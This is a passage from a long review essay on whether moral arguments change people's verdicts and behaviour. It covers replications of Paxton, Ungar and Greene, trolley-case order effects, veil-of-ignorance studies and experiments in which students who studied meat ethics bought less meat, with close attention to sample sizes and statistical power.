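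McHugh and colleagues suspect that fewer people changed their verdict than in Haidt's interviews because no interviewer was present. That is plausible, but the original study had only 31 participants, too few to read much into the difference. If they are right, some of the few apparent successes in Haidt's interviews came from the interviewer's presence rather than the argument.

Rebutting people's objections is a limited kind of argument, however, because it gives them little reason to think the act is permissible. And if most people don't believe the siblings escaped harm, repeating that they did is unlikely to persuade them. Researchers need to compare a better argument with a worse one to find out whether people respond to an argument's quality.

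### A strong argument, a weak one and time to think

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave people a story of consensual incest between adult siblings, then an argument defending what the siblings had done. They varied whether the argument was strong or weak and how long people had to deliberate. According to *reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, Sykora's Czech report on the experiment, the sample was 142 people from the Harvard Study Pool.

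Both groups read a defence of incest, so an advantage for the strong argument would be hard to explain by participants guessing which answer the researchers wanted. If Greene's dual-process model is right, that advantage should grow when people have time to reflect.

The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had extra time to deliberate. The story had seemed to show that moral reasoning is powerless, but this result suggests that reasoning works if people have time for it. The comparison doesn't show how many people reversed their verdict.

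The result did not replicate well. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with Czech students. They preregistered both replications, publicly recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the data. Participants read the story and either a strong or a weak argument, then rated how acceptable the act was, either immediately or after two minutes to reflect. Prochazka (2020) published the data from the first replication in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*.

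In the first replication, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument, the time to reflect, nor the combination of the two affected the ratings. In the second, with 717 students, the strength of the argument had a very small effect, which was no larger among students given two minutes to reflect than among those given none. Herec and colleagues conclude that the effect Paxton and colleagues reported either doesn't exist or depends on the context or the people taking part.

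Arguments may still have affected the Czech students' verdicts. All of them read an argument in favour of the siblings, so if the strong and weak arguments had both moved ratings by a whole point, the comparison between them would have come out the same. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed a third group who rated the act without reading any argument.

### Why the interaction needs a larger sample

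Paxton and colleagues had found what statisticians call an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (the strength of the argument) depends on another (the time to reflect). An interaction is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (strong − weak, with time) − (strong − weak, without time)

That sum combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample and each with its own random error. By contrast, the main effect of argument strength compares the half of the sample that read the strong argument with the half that read the weak one.

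We can work out how much this matters. Let N people divide equally among the four groups, and let σ be the standard deviation of their ratings within each group. The standard error of an estimate, which is the amount by which it typically misses the true value through chance, is then:

- for the main effect, 2σ/√N
- for the interaction, 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as a main effect's. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many people.

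Interactions are also often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. If the strong argument has an advantage of 0.5 standard deviations when people have time to reflect and 0.25 when they don't, the main effect is the average, 0.375, and the interaction is the difference, 0.25. Detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect would then take nine times as many people. Paxton and colleagues reported a more extreme pattern, in which the advantage vanishes without time to reflect. In that case the interaction is twice the size of the main effect and just as easy to detect. But detecting it would still take four times as many people as detecting the strong argument's advantage in a simpler experiment where everyone has time to reflect.

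The next table applies these formulas to the three samples. It shows how large each effect would have to be, in standard deviations, for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level. That is about 2.8 standard errors.

| Sample | Main effect of argument strength | Interaction with time |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues, 142 people | 0.47 | 0.94 |
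| Herec and colleagues, 347 people | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Herec and colleagues, 717 people | 0.21 | 0.42 |

With 142 people, the study could reliably detect only a very large interaction. Any estimate below about 0.66 standard deviations would not have been significant, so a smaller interaction could reach significance only if the study happened to overestimate it. If the true interaction were 0.3 standard deviations, for instance, the study would have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of detecting it, and would have overestimated its size by a factor of two or more whenever it did.

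An interaction of 0.94 would almost certainly have appeared in both Czech samples, so the replications are strong evidence against an effect that large, at least among Czech students. They are much weaker evidence against a small effect. A study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2.

### What else might explain the gap

Chance is the simplest explanation for the original result, but differences between the participants may also have mattered. People in a Harvard study pool may be more used to weighing arguments for shocking conclusions than Czech students are, or may have started with different views about incest. An argument also has little room to move ratings toward one end of the scale if nearly everyone in the sample already rates the act close to that end.

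Translation could also matter, because an argument that seems clearly stronger than another in English may lose some of its advantage in Czech. The small effect of argument strength in the second replication suggests that the students noticed some difference, though perhaps a slight one. Researchers could check this directly by asking other Czech students to rate the quality of the two arguments without giving a verdict on the siblings.

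Researchers also can't easily control whether people think about an argument. Students given no time to reflect could still have thought about it as they read, and students given two minutes could have spent them thinking about something else. If so, the two groups may have differed less in how much they deliberated than the researchers intended.

The dumbfounding studies suggest that some participants may also have doubted the story's assurances that the siblings would not be harmed. Someone who thinks the siblings are bound to suffer has a reason to reject any defence that assumes they won't, however well it is put. Two more minutes might only give that person time to think of other ways the siblings could get hurt. If the Czech students doubted the assurances more than the Harvard participants did, fewer of them would have been open to a strong argument. Future replications could test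 this by asking participants whether they believe the assurances, then checking whether the strong argument has more effect on those who do.

### Are reflective people more tolerant of incest?

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing more and less reflective people. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, gave 572 American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, three mathematical puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants also judged a story about Dave and Laura, a brother and sister at college who kiss passionately in secret. On average, participants rated the kissing 82 out of 100 for wrongness.

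For the main question, participants imagined a country where everyone had decided together that such behaviour was OK, then said whether it would be wrong for someone who grew up there. Sixty-four per cent said it would. People who solved more puzzles were less likely to say so, with a correlation of −0.17, and −0.31 in a second study of 126 people. Reflective people were also more lenient about wearing pyjamas to the office in the imaginary country, but no more lenient about selling fake concert tickets, which hurts the buyers whatever the local customs are.

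In the larger study, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin found that the association remained after they allowed for age, sex, political views and attention to bodily feelings. For each extra puzzle people solved, their odds of calling the kissing wrong in the other country were about a quarter lower. In the smaller study, the association also remained after they adjusted for education and conservative views on sexual morality. Still, a correlation of −0.17 is weak, since it means that puzzle scores accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

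None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. The participants read no argument and gave their verdicts only once. The people who did well on the puzzles may never have had a strong reaction against the siblings to overcome. According to *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, reflective and intuitive people may differ from the start of a task instead of coming to differ as they think it through. Reflective people may also differ from others in some way the researchers didn't measure, such as how they were brought up.

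Even if reflection did make people more lenient, they would have done the reflecting on their own. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin distinguish this from persuasion by others, which Haidt's model allows for and which they didn't test. Their question about the imaginary country is also easier to answer leniently than the question about Julie and Mark, because someone who thinks that Dave and Laura are doing something very wrong can still say that it would be fine in a place where everybody had agreed to allow it.

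## Do reflection, comparing cases or a change of viewpoint move verdicts?

The people who did well on the puzzles may have been lenient about incest all along. To find out whether reflection changes verdicts, researchers have to make some people reflect, leave others alone, and compare their answers. They have also tried showing people two conflicting cases, or asking them to judge a case without knowing which person in it they would be. In most of these experiments, participants do the reasoning themselves instead of being given an argument for the conclusion, so they get fewer hints about which answer the researchers want.

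### Making people reflect

*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* also reports an experiment that Paxton, Ungar and Greene ran before the one with strong and weak defences of incest. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test to put people in a reflective frame of mind. Noticing that the tempting answer to a puzzle is wrong might lead someone to distrust her first answer to a moral question too. They randomly assigned people to solve the puzzles either before or after judging three dilemmas.

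Pereira's (2024) *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* reproduces the dilemmas. In one, the captain of a damaged submarine can save his crew only by shooting a wounded sailor who is dying anyway. In another, a mother hiding from soldiers must smother her crying baby, or the soldiers will find and kill everyone in the cellar, including the baby. The third is the footbridge case.

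People who solved the puzzles first rated the killings more acceptable, averaging 3.77 on a seven-point scale against 3.25 in the other group (d = 0.43). In the puzzles-first group, those who solved more puzzles also found the killings more acceptable (a correlation of 0.39), while the other group showed almost no such correlation. Greene's model predicts this pattern. But the difference between the groups was barely significant, and the researchers excluded 39 per cent of participants. Both averages were also below the midpoint of 4, so the typical verdict shifted but did not reverse.

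Later attempts to repeat the experiment mostly failed. The table gives the average acceptability ratings Pereira reports. A positive d means the puzzles made people more accepting.

| Study | People analysed | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues (2012) | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Attie and Knobe (2017) | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 |
| Fereday (2019) | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
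| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

The average d across the three replications, weighted by sample size, is about 0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.18. This is consistent with a small effect but not with one of 0.43. Paxton and colleagues reported a successful replication in 2014, using a dilemma based on *Sophie's Choice*, but its main comparison seems to have involved only about 17 people.

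Many people who take online surveys already know the original puzzles and can recall the answers without reflecting, which could explain a failure to replicate. Pereira's replication, a student project, therefore used less familiar puzzles, although 63 per cent of the sample still said they recognised them at least somewhat. As in the original study, people in the puzzles-first group who solved more puzzles were more accepting of the killings, but the correlation was no longer significant when Pereira removed one participant who had finished the survey in 95 seconds.

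The three dilemmas also differ in how repellent their conclusions are. In Pereira's sample, about three-quarters of people rated two of the killings below the midpoint, but only 40 per cent did so for the third. An average across all three therefore mixes conclusions that most people reject with one that divides them.

### Thinking about reasons

Solving puzzles is an indirect way to get people to reflect on killing. Ng, Luke and Gawronski directly told people either to think about the reasons for their answers or to rely on their intuitions. Kara-Yakoubian reports that they ran three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, each of whom judged 48 dilemmas.

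The researchers needed so many cases because a single verdict can have more than one explanation. Someone who refuses to push the man may be following a moral norm against killing, or may just dislike intervening. The researchers therefore varied whether the benefits of acting outweighed the costs, and whether a norm forbade the action or called for it. A person is sensitive to consequences if her answers change with the benefits, and to norms if they change with the norm. If she tends to refuse whatever the details, she has a general preference for inaction.

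Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second, which tested undergraduates in a laboratory. In the third, participants who reflected on their intuitions instead did not become more sensitive to norms. Deliberation time did not consistently explain the results, so what people thought about seems to have mattered more than how much effort they put in.

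If these people moved at all, they moved away from the repellent conclusion, since greater sensitivity to norms means more opposition to causing harm. But the researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about. Someone reflecting on the footbridge case might notice that pushing the man would save five people and kill one, or that he never agreed to die.

*On the Wrong Track: Process and Content in Moral Psychology* argues that the connection between controlled thinking and utilitarian judgment is superficial. Almost everyone who gives a utilitarian verdict on a trolley case gives deontological verdicts elsewhere, so it is implausible that they hold a utilitarian theory, even implicitly. If the connection is superficial, we shouldn't expect reflection to favour one kind of verdict in general.

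### Do people use the reasons they consider?

In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma, evaluated reasons the researchers supplied, and then chose again. Some saw only reasons for the option they had picked, some only reasons for the other option, and some both. People who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was small. Most people kept their original choice, whatever reasons they saw.

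They also gave higher ratings to reasons that supported that choice. The researchers took this as a sign of bias, and it may be. But someone who chose an option for a certain reason will naturally think that reason is good, and it isn't unfair of her to still think so a few minutes later. The experiment also looked at changes of mind in both directions, so it is better evidence of how firmly people hold their first verdicts than of whether they will accept a repellent one.

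A few minutes may be too short to move verdicts. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 Princeton students taking a semester of introductory moral philosophy with 62 students who weren't. Both groups rated the same controversies at the start and end of the semester, and the analysis covered 12 of them, including abortion, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity.

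The philosophy students' ratings moved about a quarter of a point more than the control group's on a seven-point scale. The students were also more likely than the control group to reverse their verdicts, which is a rare result. However, the students had chosen their courses, and the philosophy course taught arguments on both sides. The measure also counted movement in any direction, so it doesn't show whether the students moved toward conclusions they had found repellent.

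Oktar and colleagues found that students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation grew more confident but were no more likely to change their views. The researchers suggest that philosophy changes minds mainly by giving people grounds to distrust their intuitions. If so, the debunking arguments should be effective, but the evidence is thin. A one-point fall in reliance on intuition went with only about 0.04 points more change in a student's views, and the average fall was about a quarter of a point. Half of the philosophy students also spent part of their weekly discussions reflecting on how intuition can bias us, and this had little detectable effect.

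### When a case conflicts with a principle

People may change their minds more easily when they notice a conflict between their own judgments. In Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), participants strongly endorsed, in the abstract, a principle along the lines that we should act so as to do the most good overall. They then read a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judged that following the principle would be wrong. Afterwards, they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for hours.

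So a single counterexample can change a moral belief without anyone arguing that the belief is false. But the participants became less confident in the principle and kept the intuitive verdict, as a Moorean would recommend. Anyone hoping to persuade them of the repellent conclusion would have wanted them to keep the principle and give up the verdict, which reflective equilibrium also permits.

Comparing two cases has a similar effect. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) report that people judge the switch and footbridge cases more consistently when they consider them together. But people can be consistent by accepting both killings or by condemning both, and only those who accept both have moved toward the counterintuitive conclusion.

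### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, provide the best evidence on which way people's verdicts move. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, mostly doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged, in random order, the switch case and either the push or a version in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the path of the runaway boxcar. They rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

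The next table shows how ratings depended on the order in which people judged the cases. The last column is a rough calculation from the averages. For example, the average ratings of the push and the switch were 2.3 points apart when each was judged first. Judging the push second moved its rating 0.3 points toward that of the switch, or 13 per cent of the way.

| Case | Average when first | Average when second | d | Share of the gap closed |
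|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 | 13% |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 | 31% |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 | 51% |

People who judged the switch case first had, in effect, considered the first premise of the argument for pushing. On average they approved of flipping the switch, but this made them only slightly more lenient about the push, which they still rated well on the bad side of neutral. People who started with the push or the drop became much harsher about the switch. Their average rating of it worsened by a full point, from the good side of the scale to just past neutral.

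The comparison therefore had a large effect on the contested verdict about the switch and a small one on the repellent verdict about the push. This is discouraging for someone who wants to use the switch case to justify the push. The premise that the cases don't differ in any relevant way can also lead from "pushing is wrong" to "flipping the switch is wrong", and participants moved further in that direction.

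Philosophers were as susceptible to the order of the cases as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had expected expertise to make them less so, but it made no detectable difference whether they knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they already had a stable opinion. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave the two cases the same rating when the switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The larger difference among ethicists could be due to chance, but these figures are no evidence that ethicists were less susceptible.

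The researchers also tried to reduce the effect by asking half of the participants to reflect. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would react to variants of the case. They took about twice as long over each case (a median of 98 seconds rather than 49 for the first one), but the order affected their answers just as much.

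Reflection did have another effect, which fits the findings of Ng and colleagues. The people who had to reflect rated the push and the drop as slightly worse than the others did, and were less likely to rate both of their cases the same (39 per cent against 54 per cent).

### One mechanism for revision and order effects

A person who feels some pressure to be consistent will be uncomfortable if two of her judgments conflict. She can relieve the discomfort by changing either one, and will probably change the one she holds less firmly. In the counterexample study, people were surer of their verdict on the dilemma than of the principle, so they changed the principle. In the trolley study, they were surer that pushing is wrong than that flipping the switch is right, so their verdict on the switch moved more.

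Order matters because people treat their first judgment as a commitment. Someone who has called the push very bad can stay consistent by calling the switch bad too. If she had seen the switch first, she might have approved of it before thinking of the push, and then looked for a way to distinguish the two. When the push came first, 45 per cent of people rated the two the same, compared with 24 per cent when the switch came first.

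Pressure for consistency can be good, because the argument for pushing depends on our willingness to treat like cases alike. But the two cases and the relevant considerations are the same in both orders, so someone who responded only to those considerations would reach the same verdicts in each. If the order determines which belief she revises, she has become more consistent but not necessarily closer to the truth.

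Anchoring could also explain the result, instead of consistency. People may have adjusted their second rating from their first without thinking about how the cases relate, and this too would most affect verdicts they were unsure about. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask participants to judge an unrelated act between the trolley cases. The effect should then become much weaker if it comes from anchoring, but persist if it comes from a commitment to treat like cases alike.

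There is some evidence that people also choose principles to fit their verdicts. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. It applies equally to the push and the drop, since both use a person's body to stop the boxcar. Yet 60 per cent of the non-philosophers who had judged the push endorsed the doctrine, against 50 per cent of those who had judged the drop. Physical contact probably made the push seem worse, and the doctrine was a convenient explanation. Among philosophers the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

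The order of the cases did not reliably affect which principles philosophers endorsed. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine if they had judged the switch case first (62 per cent against 46 per cent). The 2015 study did not find this difference (59 per cent against 62 per cent).

### Judging from behind a veil of ignorance

The most promising evidence that people can reason their way to a repellent conclusion comes from experiments that change participants' viewpoint. Rawls proposed that we choose the principles for a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what our position in it would be. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied this idea to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants.

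To apply this reasoning to the footbridge case, you imagine that you will be one of the six people whose lives are at stake, with an equal chance of being each of them. You therefore have a five in six chance of being on the track and a one in six chance of being on the bridge. You then ask what you would want to happen, given those chances.

| Your position | Chance of being there | If nobody pushes | If someone pushes |
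|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five on the track | 5/6 | You die | You live |
| The man on the bridge | 1/6 | You live | You die |
| Your overall chance of dying | – | 5/6 (83%) | 1/6 (17%) |

If you want to live, you should want someone to push. Finally, you return to the ordinary case, in which the man on the bridge is somebody else, and say whether pushing him is morally acceptable. Greene, quoted in The Ladders, says the exercise doesn't require you to have warm feelings for humanity, only to ask what you would want if the probabilities were equal.

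People who had gone through this exercise were more likely to give utilitarian answers afterwards. *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017) had already reported the effect for the footbridge case in two studies. The effect also appeared in a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars, and a choice between donating to a more or a less effective charity. The charity result matters because people were giving away real money instead of rating an imaginary act.

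In the footbridge result, judgments shifted toward a conclusion that most people reject. None of the reflection experiments reliably produced such a shift. Because the result is a difference between groups, it shows that more people approved of pushing after the exercise, but not that most people did. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effect requires impartial thinking and can't be explained by anchoring on the first answer, thinking about probabilities, or general perspective-taking.

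The veil's great advantage as a way to reach a fair moral verdict is that it prevents people from favouring themselves. A slaveholder who had to choose a society without knowing whether he would be free or enslaved would have a strong reason to reject slavery. But self-interest can't explain why people condemn the push, so in this case the veil doesn't remove an obvious bias. Instead, it gives people a new reason to approve of the push, which is that everyone would have wanted it if they hadn't known where they would be standing.

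A critic can reply that the man on the bridge knows where he is standing and never accepted the gamble. The same probabilities would also support killing a healthy patient so that his organs could save five others. Someone who finds that monstrous has a counterexample to the method, much like the one that weakened people's belief in a utilitarian principle. Rawls would not have let people behind the veil assume an equal chance of being in each position. He thought they should compare the worst outcome of each option, and in the footbridge case that is death either way.

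The argument for the veil is stronger when people have something to gain. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked whether hospitals short of ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic should give priority to younger patients. They ran a preregistered study with 414 people and a replication with 1,276. Some participants considered which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. Someone with an even chance of being either patient can expect more years of life if the younger one has priority.

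The exercise increased support for saving younger patients and reversed the overall opposition among older participants. The effect was large, but the policy is contested, and older people had an obvious reason to oppose it. They could change their minds by setting aside self-interest, whereas accepting the push requires setting aside a moral objection.

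## Do philosophical arguments change how much meat people buy?

Nobody can observe whether the argument for pushing the man changes what people do, because hardly anyone will ever face that choice. Meat is a better test because students buy food several times a week, tills record their purchases, and philosophers have a short argument that much of this food is wrong to eat. Unlike approving of an imaginary push, accepting that argument would also require most people to give up something they enjoy.

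### Rachels's argument

The American philosopher James Rachels set out the case in a ten-page essay called "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism". He gave a shorter version in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and ethics* (1998), which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason.
2. Modern factory farms make animals suffer considerably.
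3. We could easily nourish ourselves without eating those animals, so our only reason for eating them is that we enjoy the taste.
4. That enjoyment is not a good enough reason for causing so much suffering.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to produce and eat factory-farmed meat.

DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism*, says that Rachels relies on very weak moral assumptions. This strengthens a philosophical argument, because a weak assumption claims little and is hard to deny. Rachels's premises do not include the claim that animals have rights, or that a pig matters as much as a person. He thought that virtually everyone already accepts the first premise.

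The second premise is factual. The third is partly factual too, and a student might object that she also eats meat because it is cheap, convenient or part of her family's cooking. She would then have to ask whether those reasons are good enough.

The argument also moves quickly from producing meat to eating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, most contemporary arguments for vegetarianism start from the wrongness of producing meat and then claim that consuming it bears some wrongful relation to that production. A common objection is that one person's purchases make no important difference to farming. Perrine answers in *Consequentialism, Animal Ethics, and the Value of Valuing* that people who keep eating meat when they know where it comes from fail to disvalue its origins as they should. Whichever link is used, the argument needs a fifth premise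 to connect consumption to production. A reader with a credence of 0.9 in each of the five premises can coherently have a credence as low as 0.5 in the conclusion, and so remain undecided.

Before they studied the issue, most students in the experiments below didn't agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, but they weren't far from agreeing. In a group that had not taken the class on meat, 29 per cent agreed, and the average answer was about half a point to the "disagree" side of the midpoint on a seven-point scale. Many had probably heard arguments for vegetarianism already. This is a milder case than incest or the footbridge, and the researchers picked it partly because they expected students' opinions on it to be unstable.

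### A class on meat and a class on charity

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, began with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. The meat groups read an essay by Rachels and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, who presented considerations on both sides. They could also watch an 11-minute video that promoted vegetarianism and included factory farm footage. The charity groups had a similar lesson with an essay by Singer.

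Two of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer, had taught the topic before and expected students to buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable change, because he had earlier found that ethics professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat was bad, but reported eating about as much of it.

About a week later, 1,032 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat groups, 43 per cent agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity groups. Average ratings differed by 0.58 points (d = 0.35). The gap in intentions was smaller, with 42 per cent of the meat groups and 37 per cent of the charity groups planning to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food when it was available.

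The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. They focused mainly on purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, since cheaper purchases tend to be drinks and snacks. Before the class, 52 per cent of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. Students didn't know that anyone would look at their receipts, so they had no reason to change what they bought to please the researchers.

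Most of the fall in meat purchases seems to have come from many students buying meat a little less often, rather than from a few giving it up. Among the students with enough receipts to judge, the researchers identified only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had never bought meat in the first place. They found no sign that the effect faded over the following weeks, but they had too few receipts to be sure.

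### How secure is the result?

Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimated that the class reduced the odds that a larger purchase contained meat by about 28 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 46 per cent. The effect is probably real, but it could be very small. The estimate accounts for any differences between the groups and over time, and for repeated purchases by the same student. Forty receipts from one student carry less information than 40 from different people because they all reflect one person's tastes, so treating them as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

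Students were not assigned fully at random either. In the spring, the university's enrolment system sorted most of them into paired groups more or less by chance, but the researchers couldn't arrange this in the autumn. Still, students could not have known which groups would study meat, and meat made up almost the same share of both groups' purchases beforehand.

The researchers did not originally plan to use the receipts. They had registered a different test in advance, in which every student got a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that had just improved its vegan menu. Only a third of students used the voucher, and in both groups 10 per cent of those who used it bought a meal without meat. The true difference between the groups could have been up to about six percentage points in either direction, so the result is consistent with most of the effect seen in the receipts but does not confirm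 it.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) ran the class again in autumn 2019, with 730 students in three courses, and registered their tests of the receipts in advance. All the students read and discussed Rachels. The researchers compared these students' receipts with those of 226 students who were not taking any of the courses. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases among those who took the class, and barely changed in the comparison group.

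These figures come from only 113 students, because fewer than expected had paid with their student cards. But an analysis planned beforehand found a second fall of similar size, so the first is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Did the footage do the work?

In the 2020 experiment, 54 per cent of students who had watched the whole video agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 38 per cent of those who hadn't watched it. The video may not have caused this difference, because students chose whether to watch it, and those already uneasy about meat may have been more willing to.

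The later experiment removed that choice by showing the video at the start of about half of the discussion groups. Students could leave the room, but only one did. The video's apparent advantage disappeared. Agreement rose from 35 to 51 per cent in the groups that saw it and from 37 to 56 per cent in those that didn't. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In the groups that saw the video, 36 per cent pledged, compared with 41 per cent in the others. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

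The receipts are harder to interpret. The table gives the percentage of purchases that contained meat before and after the class in both experiments.

| Students | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: studied meat | 28.1 → 24.8 | 51.6 → 45.3 |
| 2020: studied charity | 27.9 → 28.7 | 51.6 → 51.9 |
| 2023: studied meat, with video | 29.6 → 20.9 | 51.4 → 36.7 |
| 2023: studied meat, no video | 29.8 → 25.1 | 50.0 → 46.8 |
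| 2023: took none of the courses | 30.7 → 30.4 | 52.0 → 53.0 |

Students who saw the video cut back more. Using the published confidence intervals, we estimate that the difference between the two groups' falls was 4 points for all purchases, give or take 6.5, and 11.5 points for larger purchases, give or take 10.7.

The confidence interval for the second estimate only just excludes zero, but the calculation treats every receipt as independent, and only about 90 students made larger purchases both before and after the class. The footage may well have added to the effect on purchases, but this sample is too small to tell.

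The reading and discussion seem to have had an effect on their own. Without the video, meat fell from 30 to 25 per cent of all purchases, although the drop was barely statistically significant and nearly disappeared among the larger purchases. There is much stronger evidence that the class could change opinions without the video.

This result is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes that arguments matter. It also goes against what we would expect from Haidt's model, since film of suffering animals should trigger stronger intuitions than ten pages of philosophy. But Rachels's essay describes the suffering too, so students who didn't see the video could still have been upset by what they read.

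### The example set by the teacher

All the teaching assistants who taught the meat classes in the first experiment were vegetarians. Students might have been copying a teaching assistant they liked, or learned from one that a person can live well without meat.

Most of the teaching assistants in the second experiment ate meat, so Schwitzgebel and colleagues could check whether the assistants' diet explained the effect. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among students with vegetarian assistants, and from 28 to 23 per cent among those with non-vegetarian assistants. The assistants' diet therefore can't explain the whole effect.

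The assistants' stated diets did seem to affect what students said and promised. Students whose assistants had said they were vegetarian ended up about half a point more critical of meat than those whose assistants had said they weren't. Across seven courses, including four the researchers had taught earlier, 39 per cent of students with openly vegetarian assistants pledged to avoid meat for a day, compared with 22 per cent of those whose assistants openly ate meat. However, the assistants chose whether to reveal their diets and may have differed in other ways.

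Classmates probably mattered too. The share of students who took the pledge ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across discussion groups. One assistant reported that before she could leave the room, a student stood up and announced that they were pledging, and that this seemed to encourage others to follow.

The pledge illustrates that people can change their conduct without changing their moral judgment. Of the 248 students who said on the questionnaire that they had pledged, 63 did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. Some may have pledged because they were curious, worried about the climate, or going along with the others in the room. The 39 per cent pledge rate therefore doesn't measure the share of students persuaded by Rachels.

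No one has yet separated the effect of discussing the essay from the effect of reading it, because every student in the meat classes did both. In 2020, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent among one assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's, which suggests that something about the discussions mattered. But the differences between assistants' students in the follow-up were small enough to be due to chance.

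### Climate and health facts without a moral argument

Facts alone might have produced a similar result. In 2020, the economists Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante published an experiment with 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College, also in southern California. Half the classes spent about 55 minutes on how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet benefits health, while the other half heard about economic inequality.

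Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise the results from 49,289 lunches and dinners. In the classes that heard about climate and health, the share of meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly rose almost to its starting level by the end of the academic year. In the other classes it stayed at 65 to 67 per cent. The two groups differed by several points before anyone had heard a lecture, which can happen when a study assigns ten whole classes instead of individual students. In a 2023 follow-up, however, Jalil and colleagues reported that students were still buying less meat after three years, so it is unclear how long the effect of such lectures lasts.

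Climate change is a moral issue, but telling someone that beef production warms the planet makes a moral argument only if she supplies a premise about what she owes to other people. Telling her that vegetables are good for her heart requires no such premise, so if she eats fewer burgers to avoid a heart attack, she hasn't been persuaded of a moral conclusion.

The lecture at Occidental cut meat purchases by about 4 percentage points. At Riverside, the 2020 class on Rachels cut them by roughly the same amount across all purchases, once we subtract the small rise in the charity group. We can't tell from this which worked better, because the colleges, menus and ways of counting differed. But a fall of a few points isn't evidence that the moral part of Rachels's argument had an effect, since facts alone seem able to cause a fall of that size.

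A fair test would give two groups the same account of factory farming and ask only one of them to consider whether enjoying the taste of meat justifies the suffering. A third group could consider a weak version of the same argument, as some people did in the incest experiments. None of the meat experiments made either comparison. They show that a class on meat ethics can change what students buy, but not that Rachels's reasoning caused the change.

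### What other attempts to reduce meat-eating achieved

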